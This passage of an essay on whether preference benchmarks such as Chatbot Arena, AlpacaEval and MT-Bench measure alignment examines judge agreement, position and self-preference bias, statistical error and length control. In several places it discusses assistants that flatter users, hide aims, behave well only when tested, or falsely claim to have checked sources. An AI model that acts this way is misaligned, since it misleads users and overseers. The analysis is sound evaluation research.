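A defender of the preference view can reply that alignment means giving people what they would prefer if they knew the facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses this idea as "informed preferences". This definition handles the cake pan example well, because an informed baker would choose the other answer. But the arena records what people chose without checking the answers, so its votes are only evidence of what informed users would choose, and someone has to find out how good that evidence is.

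The defender might also argue that voters' mistakes cancel out over millions of votes, but this is true only of mistakes that are equally common whichever model is answering. Those add noise and shrink the gaps between models without favouring any of them. But some model errors are harder to notice than others. A model that states its errors more confidently gains a little from every careless vote, and collecting more votes makes its score more precise without removing that advantage.

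The definition of a better model also affects how to read claims about progress. In a 2025 reply to critics of its rules for testing unreleased models, Arena argued that developers gain little from testing many variants and keeping the luckiest, and wrote that any non-trivial gain in score "has to come from substantial model improvements". If a better model is by definition one that people prefer, any gain that isn't due to luck is an improvement. But if a better model is one that is more accurate or more honest, Arena's claim is empirical and might be false.

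### Helpfulness under its own name

People who build these benchmarks often describe them modestly. AlpacaEval's leaderboard page warns that the benchmark is not a gold-standard evaluation and "does not evaluate the safety of any of the models". Chiang and colleagues write that their study assesses helpfulness but overlooks safety, which needs to be evaluated in parallel. The Zephyr and MT-Bench papers include similar caveats, though both also use the language of alignment.

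An assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and these caveats suggest that a preference score measures only its helpfulness. Papers should therefore report a gain in win rate as a gain in helpfulness. This view keeps most of the appeal of the preference view, including the user's authority to judge the birthday poem, without implying that an assistant which writes a good scam message is well aligned.

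Whether this is right depends on how much dishonesty and harm a voter can detect. Some failures are obvious, such as an insult or an absurd claim about a familiar subject, but many are not.

The most ordinary case is a false answer to a question that the user asked because they didn't know the answer, such as the claim that bond purchases raise mortgage rates. A harder case is a false account of the assistant's own work. If an assistant writes that it has checked some figures against a company's annual report, the sentence reads the same whether or not it opened the report, and a fact-checker who confirmed every figure still wouldn't know whether it had.

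Visitors also have difficulty noticing what an answer leaves out. Suppose someone mentions that they take a blood thinner and asks which painkiller to use for a sore back. One assistant recommends ibuprofen without warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The arena's format helps here because the other answer may include the warning. If both leave it out, the visitor has no reason to suspect either.

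Other failures are visible only across conversations. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each ask the same assistant whether rent control works, and it tells each of them what they would like to hear. Each answer might be defensible alone, and each user might vote for the one they received. Only someone who read both conversations would notice the flattery. Zheng and colleagues hoped to evaluate honesty by changing the judge's prompt, but a judge given one conversation at a time couldn't detect the flattery either.

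Harm can also fall on people outside the conversation. For example, an assistant might write code for an online shop that stores customers' passwords as plain text. The owner is pleased because the shop works, and the customers learn about the passwords a year later. Some users want the harm, such as a restaurant owner who asks for fake reviews of a competitor.

Unsafe requests have little effect on the score. Chiang and colleagues report that an automatic filter flagged 3% of requests to the arena as unsafe. If the votes on all of them counted, a model that normally wins half its contests but refused every unsafe request and lost each time would see its win rate fall from 50% to 48.5%, or by about ten rating points. Complying with those requests would raise the rating slightly, and readers could not tell from the rating which the model had done.

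One objection to calling the score "helpfulness" is that the cake-pan answer only seemed helpful. Honesty and harmlessness also affect the vote to some extent, because voters punish lies when they catch them and some favour a polite refusal. The score therefore includes more than helpfulness and also misses part of it. The best reply is to accept the correction and say that the score measures how helpful an answer appears to the judge. That phrase is clumsy for a results table, but it is accurate and prompts readers to ask who the judge was.

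The qualities often compete, though separate labels can make them look independent. For example, a user who has written a weak business plan may rate an honest answer as less helpful. This is a reason to report the scores separately. If a new training method raises the win rate by ten points and lowers accuracy by five, a single number called "alignment" hides the tradeoff.

### What the system is trying to do

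Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training on human feedback, defined alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (April 2018). He calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment". Tunstall and colleagues later used the same phrase to mean behaving as users prefer.

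Christiano argues that an aligned assistant can still make mistakes, such as buying apples because it thinks its operator likes them when the operator prefers oranges. Learning about this preference would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. He notes that his definition is narrower than some others and says that a broader one would also be defensible.

Christiano wrote this five years before the first chat leaderboards, but the definition affects how to interpret them. The only thing about the tested model that affects its win rate is its answers to the test prompts. Two models that answer in the same way therefore have the same win rate, even if they would behave differently elsewhere or wrote their answers for different reasons.

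Suppose one assistant tries to help its users and another tries to get people to spend as much time with it as possible. In a short chat, the best way for the second assistant to do this is to be useful, so if someone asks for the causes of the Great Depression, an AlpacaEval prompt, both write a good list. They would behave differently if a user who had been chatting for six hours asked whether to stop for the day. AlpacaEval doesn't test this situation because it consists of single prompts.

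Two assistants with the same aim can also get different scores. If both are trying to help, the one that knows about the oranges will win more votes, and its higher win rate reflects better knowledge. When aims do affect the answers, votes may reward the wrong aim. An assistant trying to win votes would have given the confident answer about the cake pan.

Christiano warns that a model trained to produce answers people prefer may not be trying to satisfy people. He draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans are motivated to maximise it. Similarly, a model that developers selected for winning votes might have picked up some other aim that happened to win votes during training.

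The natural reply is that every behavioural test has this limit. The scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character*, which test for deception and hidden aims, are also a finite set of prompts, and a system could behave well on all of them and badly afterwards. A person could do the same, yet employers rely on interviews and references because they can't observe a new employee's motives. If this limit disqualifies preference scores, it seems to disqualify all behavioural evidence about alignment.

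The reply succeeds against the very weak complaint that a win rate proves nothing because two systems with different aims could score the same. But tests differ in how likely such systems are to score the same, and this determines how much anyone can learn from each test. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that an assistant is trying to help and a 20% chance that it is after approval. A helpful system answers an ordinary request well 95% of the time, and an approval-seeking one 94%. After seeing a good answer, the researcher should raise the 80% estimate to 80.2%. Now suppose the researcher arranges for the assistant to make a mistake that the user won't notice. A helpful system would admit it 90% of the time, and an approval-seeking one 30%. If the assistant admits the mistake, the estimate should rise from 80% to 92%.

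The percentages are invented, but the two kinds of test do differ. Arena visitors write prompts because they want an answer or are curious about the models. They have no reason to look for situations in which a helpful system and an approval-seeking one would act differently, and most of their prompts probably don't create such situations. Tests built for that purpose can mislead too, because a system that recognises the test may admit its mistake to get a good result. Researchers can also examine more than the answers, such as a model's written reasoning or internal activity. A preference score excludes this evidence because the judge compares only the answers.

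Someone who favours preference scores could object that "trying" is too vague to measure. Christiano concedes much of this. He calls his definition "extremely imprecise", says it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and thinks "what H wants" is even more problematic. He also doubts that the question makes sense for very weak systems, and it may well not make much sense for Vicuna-13B. Preference scores do contain some information about what users want, which is one of the two vague parts of the definition. But on Christiano's account, a system that misjudges what its user wants is making an error of knowledge and can still be aligned, so the scores would measure how well the system understands its users. The difficulty of measuring intent alignment is a good reason to work on measuring it, but it doesn't make a win rate a measure of it.

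### Preferences and the norms of a role

Another objection to the scores is that, even if alignment is a matter of conduct, preferences may be the wrong standard for that conduct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, which treats human preferences as the basic thing that AI systems should satisfy. They hold that preferences derive from people's reasons and values, and a record of a choice leaves the reasons out.

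Suppose a student asks an assistant for help with maths homework every evening, and each time prefers a full solution to a hint. By the end of term, the student has learned nothing and wishes it had gone differently. The student's votes were all sincere, and the student may have understood what each answer offered, but the votes didn't reflect the value the student placed on learning maths. The arena can't easily detect this problem, because its conversations averaged only 1.3 turns in Chiang and colleagues' data.

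Preferences also change, and an assistant can change them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that appealing to informed preferences doesn't solve this. If a person comes to want something because they have adapted to an addictive environment, the new preference isn't better informed than the old one, and it isn't clear which of the two an assistant should serve. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a related objection to training on preferences. The data record what annotators preferred when asked, and the finished model stays fitted to those preferences while its users and the world change. Among the benchmarks, this objection applies most strongly to AlpacaEval, because its prompts are fixed. The arena keeps collecting votes on new prompts, although it has combined old and new votes in one rating.

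Some values may not fit on one scale. A reader may compare a tender letter of condolence with a frank one and find neither better, yet not consider them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single scale is fine for narrow tasks such as travel planning or maths problems, where people can usually say how much accuracy or comfort is worth to them, but they object to using one for an assistant that works across a person's whole life. The arena gives each model one overall rating for everything from SQL queries to poetry, and can record a visitor's mixed feelings only as a tie.

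Adding up many people's preferences causes further problems. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. A simple count is enough to find out what would please users now, but not to decide whether the model ought to do it, because the stories' writers also have a claim, and one might think they should have a veto. An arena vote likewise counts only the preference of the user who casts it.

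Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that are appropriate to an AI system's role and that the people affected should negotiate. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the person wants and help the person make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It would respect the person's values even when these conflict with an immediate request, and it might refuse to harm others.

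One reply to this argument draws on the paper's own concession. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that existing training methods often do align models with the standards of a role, even though researchers describe them as alignment with preferences. When a company pays people to say which of two answers is more truthful or less harmful, the raters are judging how good each answer is *of its kind*, rather than reporting what they would like for themselves. A dog show judge similarly applies the breed standard, whatever dogs they personally prefer. The raters' judgments can serve as data about the standard, so a preference score might measure how well a model meets it.

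A preference score could measure how well answers meet a standard if the judges know the standard and apply it. Arena visitors aren't given one. LMArena tells them that "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!", which is a sensible instruction for finding out what people like. Some visitors will have an ideal of a good assistant in mind, some will be testing a riddle, and others will want the funnier answer, but the votes don't record these reasons. Model judges do receive instructions, so their scores could in principle measure how well answers meet a stated standard, as far as the judge can tell. The score should then be named after that standard. If the judge is told to pick the more helpful answer, "helpfulness" is a better name than "alignment".

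Defenders of the arena could fairly object that somebody has to write the standard Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. In practice that may be a company or a small group of researchers, and ordinary users would lose the direct say that voting gives them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to agree on the standards, but such agreement is much harder to organise than a website where users vote between two answers.

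### Where the views depend on facts

Part of this disagreement is about a word. No experiment can show whether "alignment" ought to mean being preferred, meeting a standard or trying to help. But each view also relies on claims that researchers can test:

- **Do the judges choose as users would?** The preference view needs this most. If model judges choose differently from people, their scores lose the support of the user's authority. If arena visitors choose differently from other users, a rating reflects only the visitors' tastes.
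- **How much do length and formatting affect the choice?** If a longer answer with more headings wins when the content is no better, the score partly measures presentation, and even "helpfulness" is too generous a name.
- **Do voters overlook errors evenly?** Evenly spread mistakes would mostly add noise. If confident or polished models benefit more, the ranking itself is biased.
- **Do models with higher scores also do better on separate tests of honesty and safety?** If they do, a preference score might be a useful indicator of alignment in the broad sense. Researchers would still have to rule out that both simply rise with capability, since presenting capability gains as safety gains is what critics call "safetywashing".
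- **What do developers get when they train for the score?** Arena's reply to its critics implies that they get better models. On the other views they might get answers that win votes and serve users no better, or worse.
- **Does good conduct in ordinary chats predict good conduct when a system has something to gain from behaving badly?** If it does, the argument from aims loses much of its practical force, because votes on everyday prompts would then be evidence about what a system is trying to do.

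## Whether model judges agree with people, and with which people

The best-known evidence that model judges choose as users would comes from the paper that introduced MT-Bench in 2023.

Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes by paying 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of answers from six models to MT-Bench's 80 questions. They also drew 3,000 votes at random from the arena's first 30,000. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Its preference counted only if it chose the same answer both times, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

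| Who is compared | Agreement with ties counted | Agreement with ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a graduate student (MT-Bench, first turn) | 66% | 85% |
| Two graduate students (MT-Bench, first turn) | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an arena voter | 64% | 87% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The paper's claim of "over 80% agreement" refers to the right-hand column, which leaves out ties. This removes more than a third of the comparisons in each dataset, including all those in which GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts. GPT-4's verdicts match people's about 85% of the time when neither is a tie, and about two thirds of the time overall.

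GPT-4 also agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but any judge that usually picks the majority's answer has this advantage. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, while a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. It is fairer to compare GPT-4 with the majority vote itself, which matched individual students 90% of the time without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's 85% without ties is close to that ceiling, but its 66% with ties is well below it.

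When a student disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the student GPT-4's explanation. Students called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better, but it may also show that a fluent explanation sways people who were unsure. To distinguish these possibilities, they could have shown students who agreed with GPT-4 an explanation for the opposite verdict.

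Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models' win rates, from 70% when the rates were similar to nearly 100% when they were very different.

### Newer judges on the same votes

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 2,391 of the MT-Bench comparisons to 21 model judges, the newest from March 2026. With ties left out, agreement with the human votes ranged from 79% for GPT-5.4-mini to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the best judges of 2026 did about as well as GPT-4 had in 2023.

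The same judges have become much better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively right, GPT-4o from 2024 chose it 67% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026 chose it 96%. Agreement with people hasn't risen too, most likely because GPT-4 was already near the limit set by people's disagreements with each other. Some of the newer judges' disagreement with the students may also come from detecting mistakes that the students missed.

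Norman and colleagues argue that these percentages flatter the judges. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 85% agreement but a kappa of only 0.48. Chance explains less than half of this gap, although the paper attributes the gap to chance. With ties left out, guessing is right half the time, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. With ties counted, guessing is right a third of the time, and a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 66% agreement, the figure GPT-4 got in 2023. The kappas therefore appear to include the ties that the percentages leave out.

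### Answer order and the judge's own answers

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the order of the answers affects the verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%.

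This was a hard test, since even people might not be able to tell such answers apart. When the answers came from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, GPT-4 was consistent in 98.8% of cases. On the similar pairs, it was consistent for 86% of maths and coding questions but only 42% of writing and 36% of humanities questions, which are the open-ended kinds where a preference score is most needed.

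In another test, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list, which added no new information. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in two of the 23 cases (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21 (91.3%).

Judges from 2025 and 2026 do better on some material. In Norman and colleagues' study, swapping the order of MT-Bench answers changed between 3.5% of verdicts (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 19% (Qwen 3 8B, a small open model). Those answers came from different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 65%.

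On other material, recent judges can be very unstable. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that on one dataset, GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of pairs when the order within the pair was swapped. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries and chose whichever came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one. The same model changed 12% of its verdicts on MT-Bench after a swap, so a judge that is consistent on one task may not be on another.

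Judging each pair in both orders stops position from favouring either model, but it can't recover a preference the judge doesn't have. Repeating the same comparison in the same order is an even weaker test of a judge's quality. In Norman and colleagues' study, the most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, was also the most biased by position. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. The judges gave identical scores all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but the correlations between their scores and people's were only 0.28 and 0.34. The answers all came from GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, so the result may not hold for better answers.

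A judge may also favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 was the judge. They found no such effect for GPT-3.5, and considered their data too limited to tell whether judges favour their own answers.

A judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because it might choose them for other reasons. Its answer may be better, or it may be guessing because it doesn't know which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues controlled for guessing in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how often it voted for that answer anyway. Then they replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge votes for the replacement just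 as often, authorship can't be the cause.

On average, this uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments, but the remainder varied by model. On AlpacaEval prompts, Gemma 2 9B was still 22.9 percentage points more likely to vote for its own inferior answer than for another model's. The excess was 11.9 points for the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, and the three smallest showed none.

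The bias may extend to models related to the judge, which matters because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use OpenAI judges by default. Liu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o to judge answers to Arena-Hard's prompts, and it ranked an earlier version of GPT-4o first, ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, although arena voters ranked Gemini higher. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) reports that when LLaMA-3-70B was the only judge, it ranked itself and a later version in the top two places. These cases are a reason to check whether a ranking changes with a different judge, though they don't prove favouritism.

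### From single verdicts to rankings

A judge can be wrong about many pairs of answers and still rank models correctly if its errors cancel out. Benchmark developers therefore compare the judge's ranking of models with the arena's, usually by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Dubois and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and the arena when they introduced the benchmark in 2024.

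Liu and colleagues repeated this check in 2025 with 23 models, using the arena's style-controlled ranking from April of that year:

| Benchmark | On its own | Averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.761 | 0.891 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, labels from Claude | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| IFEval | 0.919 | |

IFEval tests whether models obey precise instructions, mostly about format, and an ordinary program marks the answers. The right-hand column averages each model's rank on the benchmark with its rank on IFEval. AlpacaEval's 0.925 in that column comes mostly from IFEval, which gets 0.919 alone. IFEval matched the arena's ranking at least as well as any of the benchmarks with model judges did.

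Despite its 0.746 correlation with the arena ranking, AlpacaEval places some models far from where arena voters put them. Voters ranked Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, fifth of the 23 and the small Gemma 2 9B 16th, while length-controlled AlpacaEval ranked Gemma 12th and Llama 13th. The correlation also depends on which arena ranking is used as the standard. Against the ranking without style control, AlpacaEval's correlation rises to 0.815 and Arena-Hard's to 0.936.

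Every benchmark matched the arena less closely than its creators had reported at release. Liu and colleagues think this is because the newer models are stronger, which may make them harder to rank.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often a judge's verdict depended on the order of the answers. GPT-4o compared 15 models' answers with a baseline model's in both orders, and its two verdicts conflicted on 58.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons and 50.7% of Arena-Hard comparisons. The researchers discarded the conflicting comparisons when they built AlignEval. These percentages don't describe the benchmarks as normally run, because GPT-4o wasn't the default judge and the prompt allowed neither ties nor explanations. But they suggest that many of these comparisons contain little information about which answer is better.

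Two studies from 2026 found that agreement with the arena can be much weaker, and that it depends on the judge. Both measure agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* compared models' answers with those of a single baseline model, as AlpacaEval does, and tried many different baselines. The average tau with the arena ranking was 0.48, so on average 74% of pairs were in the same order.

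*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 arena battles between nine systems. On the English battles, each judge's tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.111 to 0.944. The worst judge agreed with people on the order of 20 of the 36 pairs of systems, barely more than chance, and the best agreed on 35. With only nine systems, the rankings alone can't show whether a judge's disagreements with people were systematic or random.

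### Very different models and near-identical ones

Papers on training methods usually compare two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The 85% agreement and the 0.98 correlation give only limited support to such comparisons, because the agreement figure describes verdicts on single pairs of answers and the correlation describes the ranking of models that often differ greatly in size and quality.

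Suppose ten models have true win rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%, and a judge's biases shift each model's score by up to two points in either direction. The judge still ranks all ten correctly, so its rank correlation with the true order is 1. But if the same judge compares two fine-tuned models with true win rates of 30% and 31%, errors of the same size could put the worse one up to three points ahead.

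A judge may need little skill to rank models that differ widely. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), models answered exam questions and various judges marked the answers. The ranking from GPT-4's marks had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, while a crude text-matching check reached 0.99. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that model judges agreed less with people when the comparison was limited to models with similar arena ratings. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes the same point about search systems, where adding more varied systems can raise the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart.

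Researchers would need human votes on fine-tuned versions of one model to show that a judge ranks those versions correctly. In one encouraging case, Gemma 2 9B rose in both the arena rankings and length-controlled win rate after Meng and colleagues trained it with SimPO. But its win rate rose by 21 points, and a gain of two points is much harder to confirm.

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) compares a new method, BPO, with SimPO on the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Their raw AlpacaEval win rates are nearly equal, at 20.9% for BPO and 20.8% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, BPO scores 16.9% and SimPO 16.6%, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. BPO's clearest lead is in the length-controlled win rate, 23.7% to 21.4%.

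### What a two-point gain can show

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are a sample of all the prompts that users might write, and a different sample would give a somewhat different win rate. If each verdict is a simple win or loss, the standard error (the typical size of this variation) for a win rate p is

√(p(1 − p) / 805)

At a 50% win rate, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points either way. The true margin is somewhat smaller because AlpacaEval's verdicts are probabilities.

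The uncertainty is larger for the gap between two models, because both scores vary. If the two scores were independent, the gap would have a standard error of √2 × 1.76, or 2.5 points. Two equally good models would then differ by two points or more about 42% of the time.

The scores aren't independent, however, because both models answer the same prompts. A prompt that is unusually hard to win probably lowers both scores and leaves the gap unchanged. A paired analysis therefore uses only the prompts on which the two models got different verdicts. With d such prompts, the standard error of the gap is roughly √d / 805.

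Suppose model B beats the baseline on 16 more prompts than model A does, which puts it two points ahead. If the two models' results differ on 300 prompts, B won 158 of those and A won 142. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the lead could easily be noise. If they differ on 100 prompts, the standard error is 1.2 points and the lead is still doubtful. If they differ on only 40, B won 28 and A won 12. The standard error is then 0.8 points, and the lead is two and a half times as large, which is fairly good evidence that it is real.

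The two win rates are the same in all three cases, so a reader who sees only the win rates can't tell which case applies. AlpacaEval's error bar for each model doesn't help either. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that one error bar per model can't in general work for every comparison on a leaderboard. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the paired difference between two models with its standard error.

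*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a study of one training method, warns against misreading the standard error of the length-controlled win rate. AlpacaEval reported a standard error of at most 0.26 points in that study, but this figure describes how well the regression fits and leaves out the variation between samples of prompts. Anyone who mistook it for the sampling error would wrongly consider a one-point gain well established. The study didn't include a paired analysis, and it treats differences of a few points as only suggestive.

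Even a paired analysis accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. It misses the slight differences between models trained with different random seeds, and it misses a judge's bias towards one model's style, which adding prompts would not remove. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

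### Whose preferences the judges predict

All these tests use human votes as the standard. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreement with people validates a judge only if the human judgments are sound and consistently collected. For example, a judge that had predicted the arena vote on cake pans would have counted as accurate, even though the winning answer was wrong.

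The MT-Bench voters were mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. They and GPT-4 had similar instructions to consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, and to ignore length. These shared instructions probably made little difference to how often GPT-4 agreed with the MT-Bench voters, because it agreed about as often with arena voters, who had no marking scheme.

Much less is known about the arena's voters. In 2023 the site required no registration, and Zheng and colleagues describe the voters in their sample only as 2,114 distinct internet addresses. Chiang and colleagues expected the users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. Voters write their own prompts, so the prompts also reflect their interests. Hobbyists and researchers may want something different from an assistant than a nurse or a retired person does, but the votes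 can't show whether they do. Arena now also collects votes in ordinary chats, and these probably come from a wider group.

Experts and ordinary voters agree fairly well on everyday prompts. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck arena votes, the students agreed with the original voters 72% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. On the first turn of MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the MT-Bench paper's authors 92% of the time and with the other raters 85% of the time.

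On more contested material, people agree much less. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people recruited online compared arguments on a single topic. Two people agreed 56% of the time, little more than chance, while the model judge matched the majority 72% of the time. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on decisions that business executives face, also found that a model judge's scores correlated better with human raters' scores than the raters' scores did with each other. The paper describes this as partly an artefact, because the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, which strengthened the correlation. The judge also missed the variety in people's opinions.

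A model judge can agree with users more often than users agree with each other, even if it always disagrees with a large minority. Suppose 60% of users always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. Two randomly chosen users agree 52% of the time. A judge that always picks the short answer agrees with a random user 60% of the time, but on every prompt it disagrees with the 40% who prefer detail.

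If these users voted in an arena, a model that gives short answers would beat an equally knowledgeable model that gives detailed ones in 60% of votes, and would lead by 70 rating points. It would have the same lead if all users had the same tastes and its answers were better on 60% of prompts. Everyone should choose the higher-rated model in the second case, but 40% of users would be better off with the other model in the first. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from a single rating, and would need several votes from each user to do so.

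## How much of the score is length and formatting

Model judges and human voters both tend to favour longer answers. To measure how much this matters in AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues gave models an extra instruction, either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as they could without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% against its own ordinary answers, which served as the baseline, and its detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

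The same model's win rate moved by 41 points depending on how much detail it was told to give. The gap between Claude 3 Opus and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was only 13 points. Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, behind Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, at 18.3%. When told to give more detail, Claude 2.1 scored 24.4%.

Some of the difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can include a step the user needs or a useful example that a concise one omits. GPT-4 rarely preferred lists padded with repetition, so it probably chose the detailed answers partly for their added content.

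AlpacaEval did not correct for length at first because the human judges in its data had biases similar to the model judge's. This became a bigger problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, because developers could then exploit the model judge's bias toward longer answers in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from a sum of terms:

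P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

Here z is the log-odds of a win, and it has three parts:

- **Model.** θ_m − θ_b is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline model.
- **Length.** d is the difference in length between the two answers to a prompt, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each further paragraph adds less than the one before. φ is the weight of length, which the regression estimates separately for each model.
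- **Prompt.** γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline model, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly the tested model's advantage depends on that difficulty. The baseline might be unusually good at coding, for example, and this term keeps such differences from blurring the other two estimates.

The regression finds the values that best predict the judge's verdicts. A program then sets the length term to zero, as if both answers were the same length, recalculates the probability of a win on each of the 805 prompts, and averages those probabilities.

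A hypothetical model with a 60% chance of winning on every prompt has log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and φ is 0.5, length contributes 0.5 × tanh(1), or about 0.38. Removing that contribution leaves log-odds of 0.025 and lowers the win rate to about 51%. If the answers were one standard deviation shorter instead, length would contribute −0.38, and removing it would raise the win rate to about 69%.

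Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the concise, ordinary and detailed answers of six models. These are the results for five of them, in per cent:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
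| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The correction shrank GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to under 10, but the instruction still made a difference. Claude 2.1 gained five points by giving more detail, enough to match the June GPT-4's ordinary answers. Either its detailed answers were better or the correction missed part of the bias, and we can't tell which from the win rates. Many papers on training methods claim improvements of less than five points.

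The correction also changed the rankings. An open model from the company Snorkel, trained by direct preference optimisation, had led Claude 3 Opus by 34.9% to 29.0%, but after the correction it trailed by 30.0% to 40.4%. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters and Claude's averaged 1,388. Snorkel's model and two other open models trained on preferences each fell eight places, while the June GPT-4, whose answers were short, rose 20. Dubois and colleagues report that the largest losses in rank were among open models trained on preferences. They consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias, though it doesn't show that anyone did so deliberately. Where models are close together, a small change in score can also cause a large fall in rank. Guanaco 13B, near the bottom of the table, fell 12 places by losing half a point.

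Controlling for length raised the win rate's rank correlation with the arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Dubois and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.07 for this improvement, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 comparison, however, the raw win rate matched the arena's style-controlled ranking slightly better than the length-controlled win rate did.

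Length control also creates a new way to cheat. Someone can cut a model's worst answers to a few characters and leave its best ones intact. The regression then attributes the model's losses to short answers and predicts that it would do well at full length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. They added a small penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the regression explains results by the model's general advantage before it uses length. The penalty reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

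### Length in preference training

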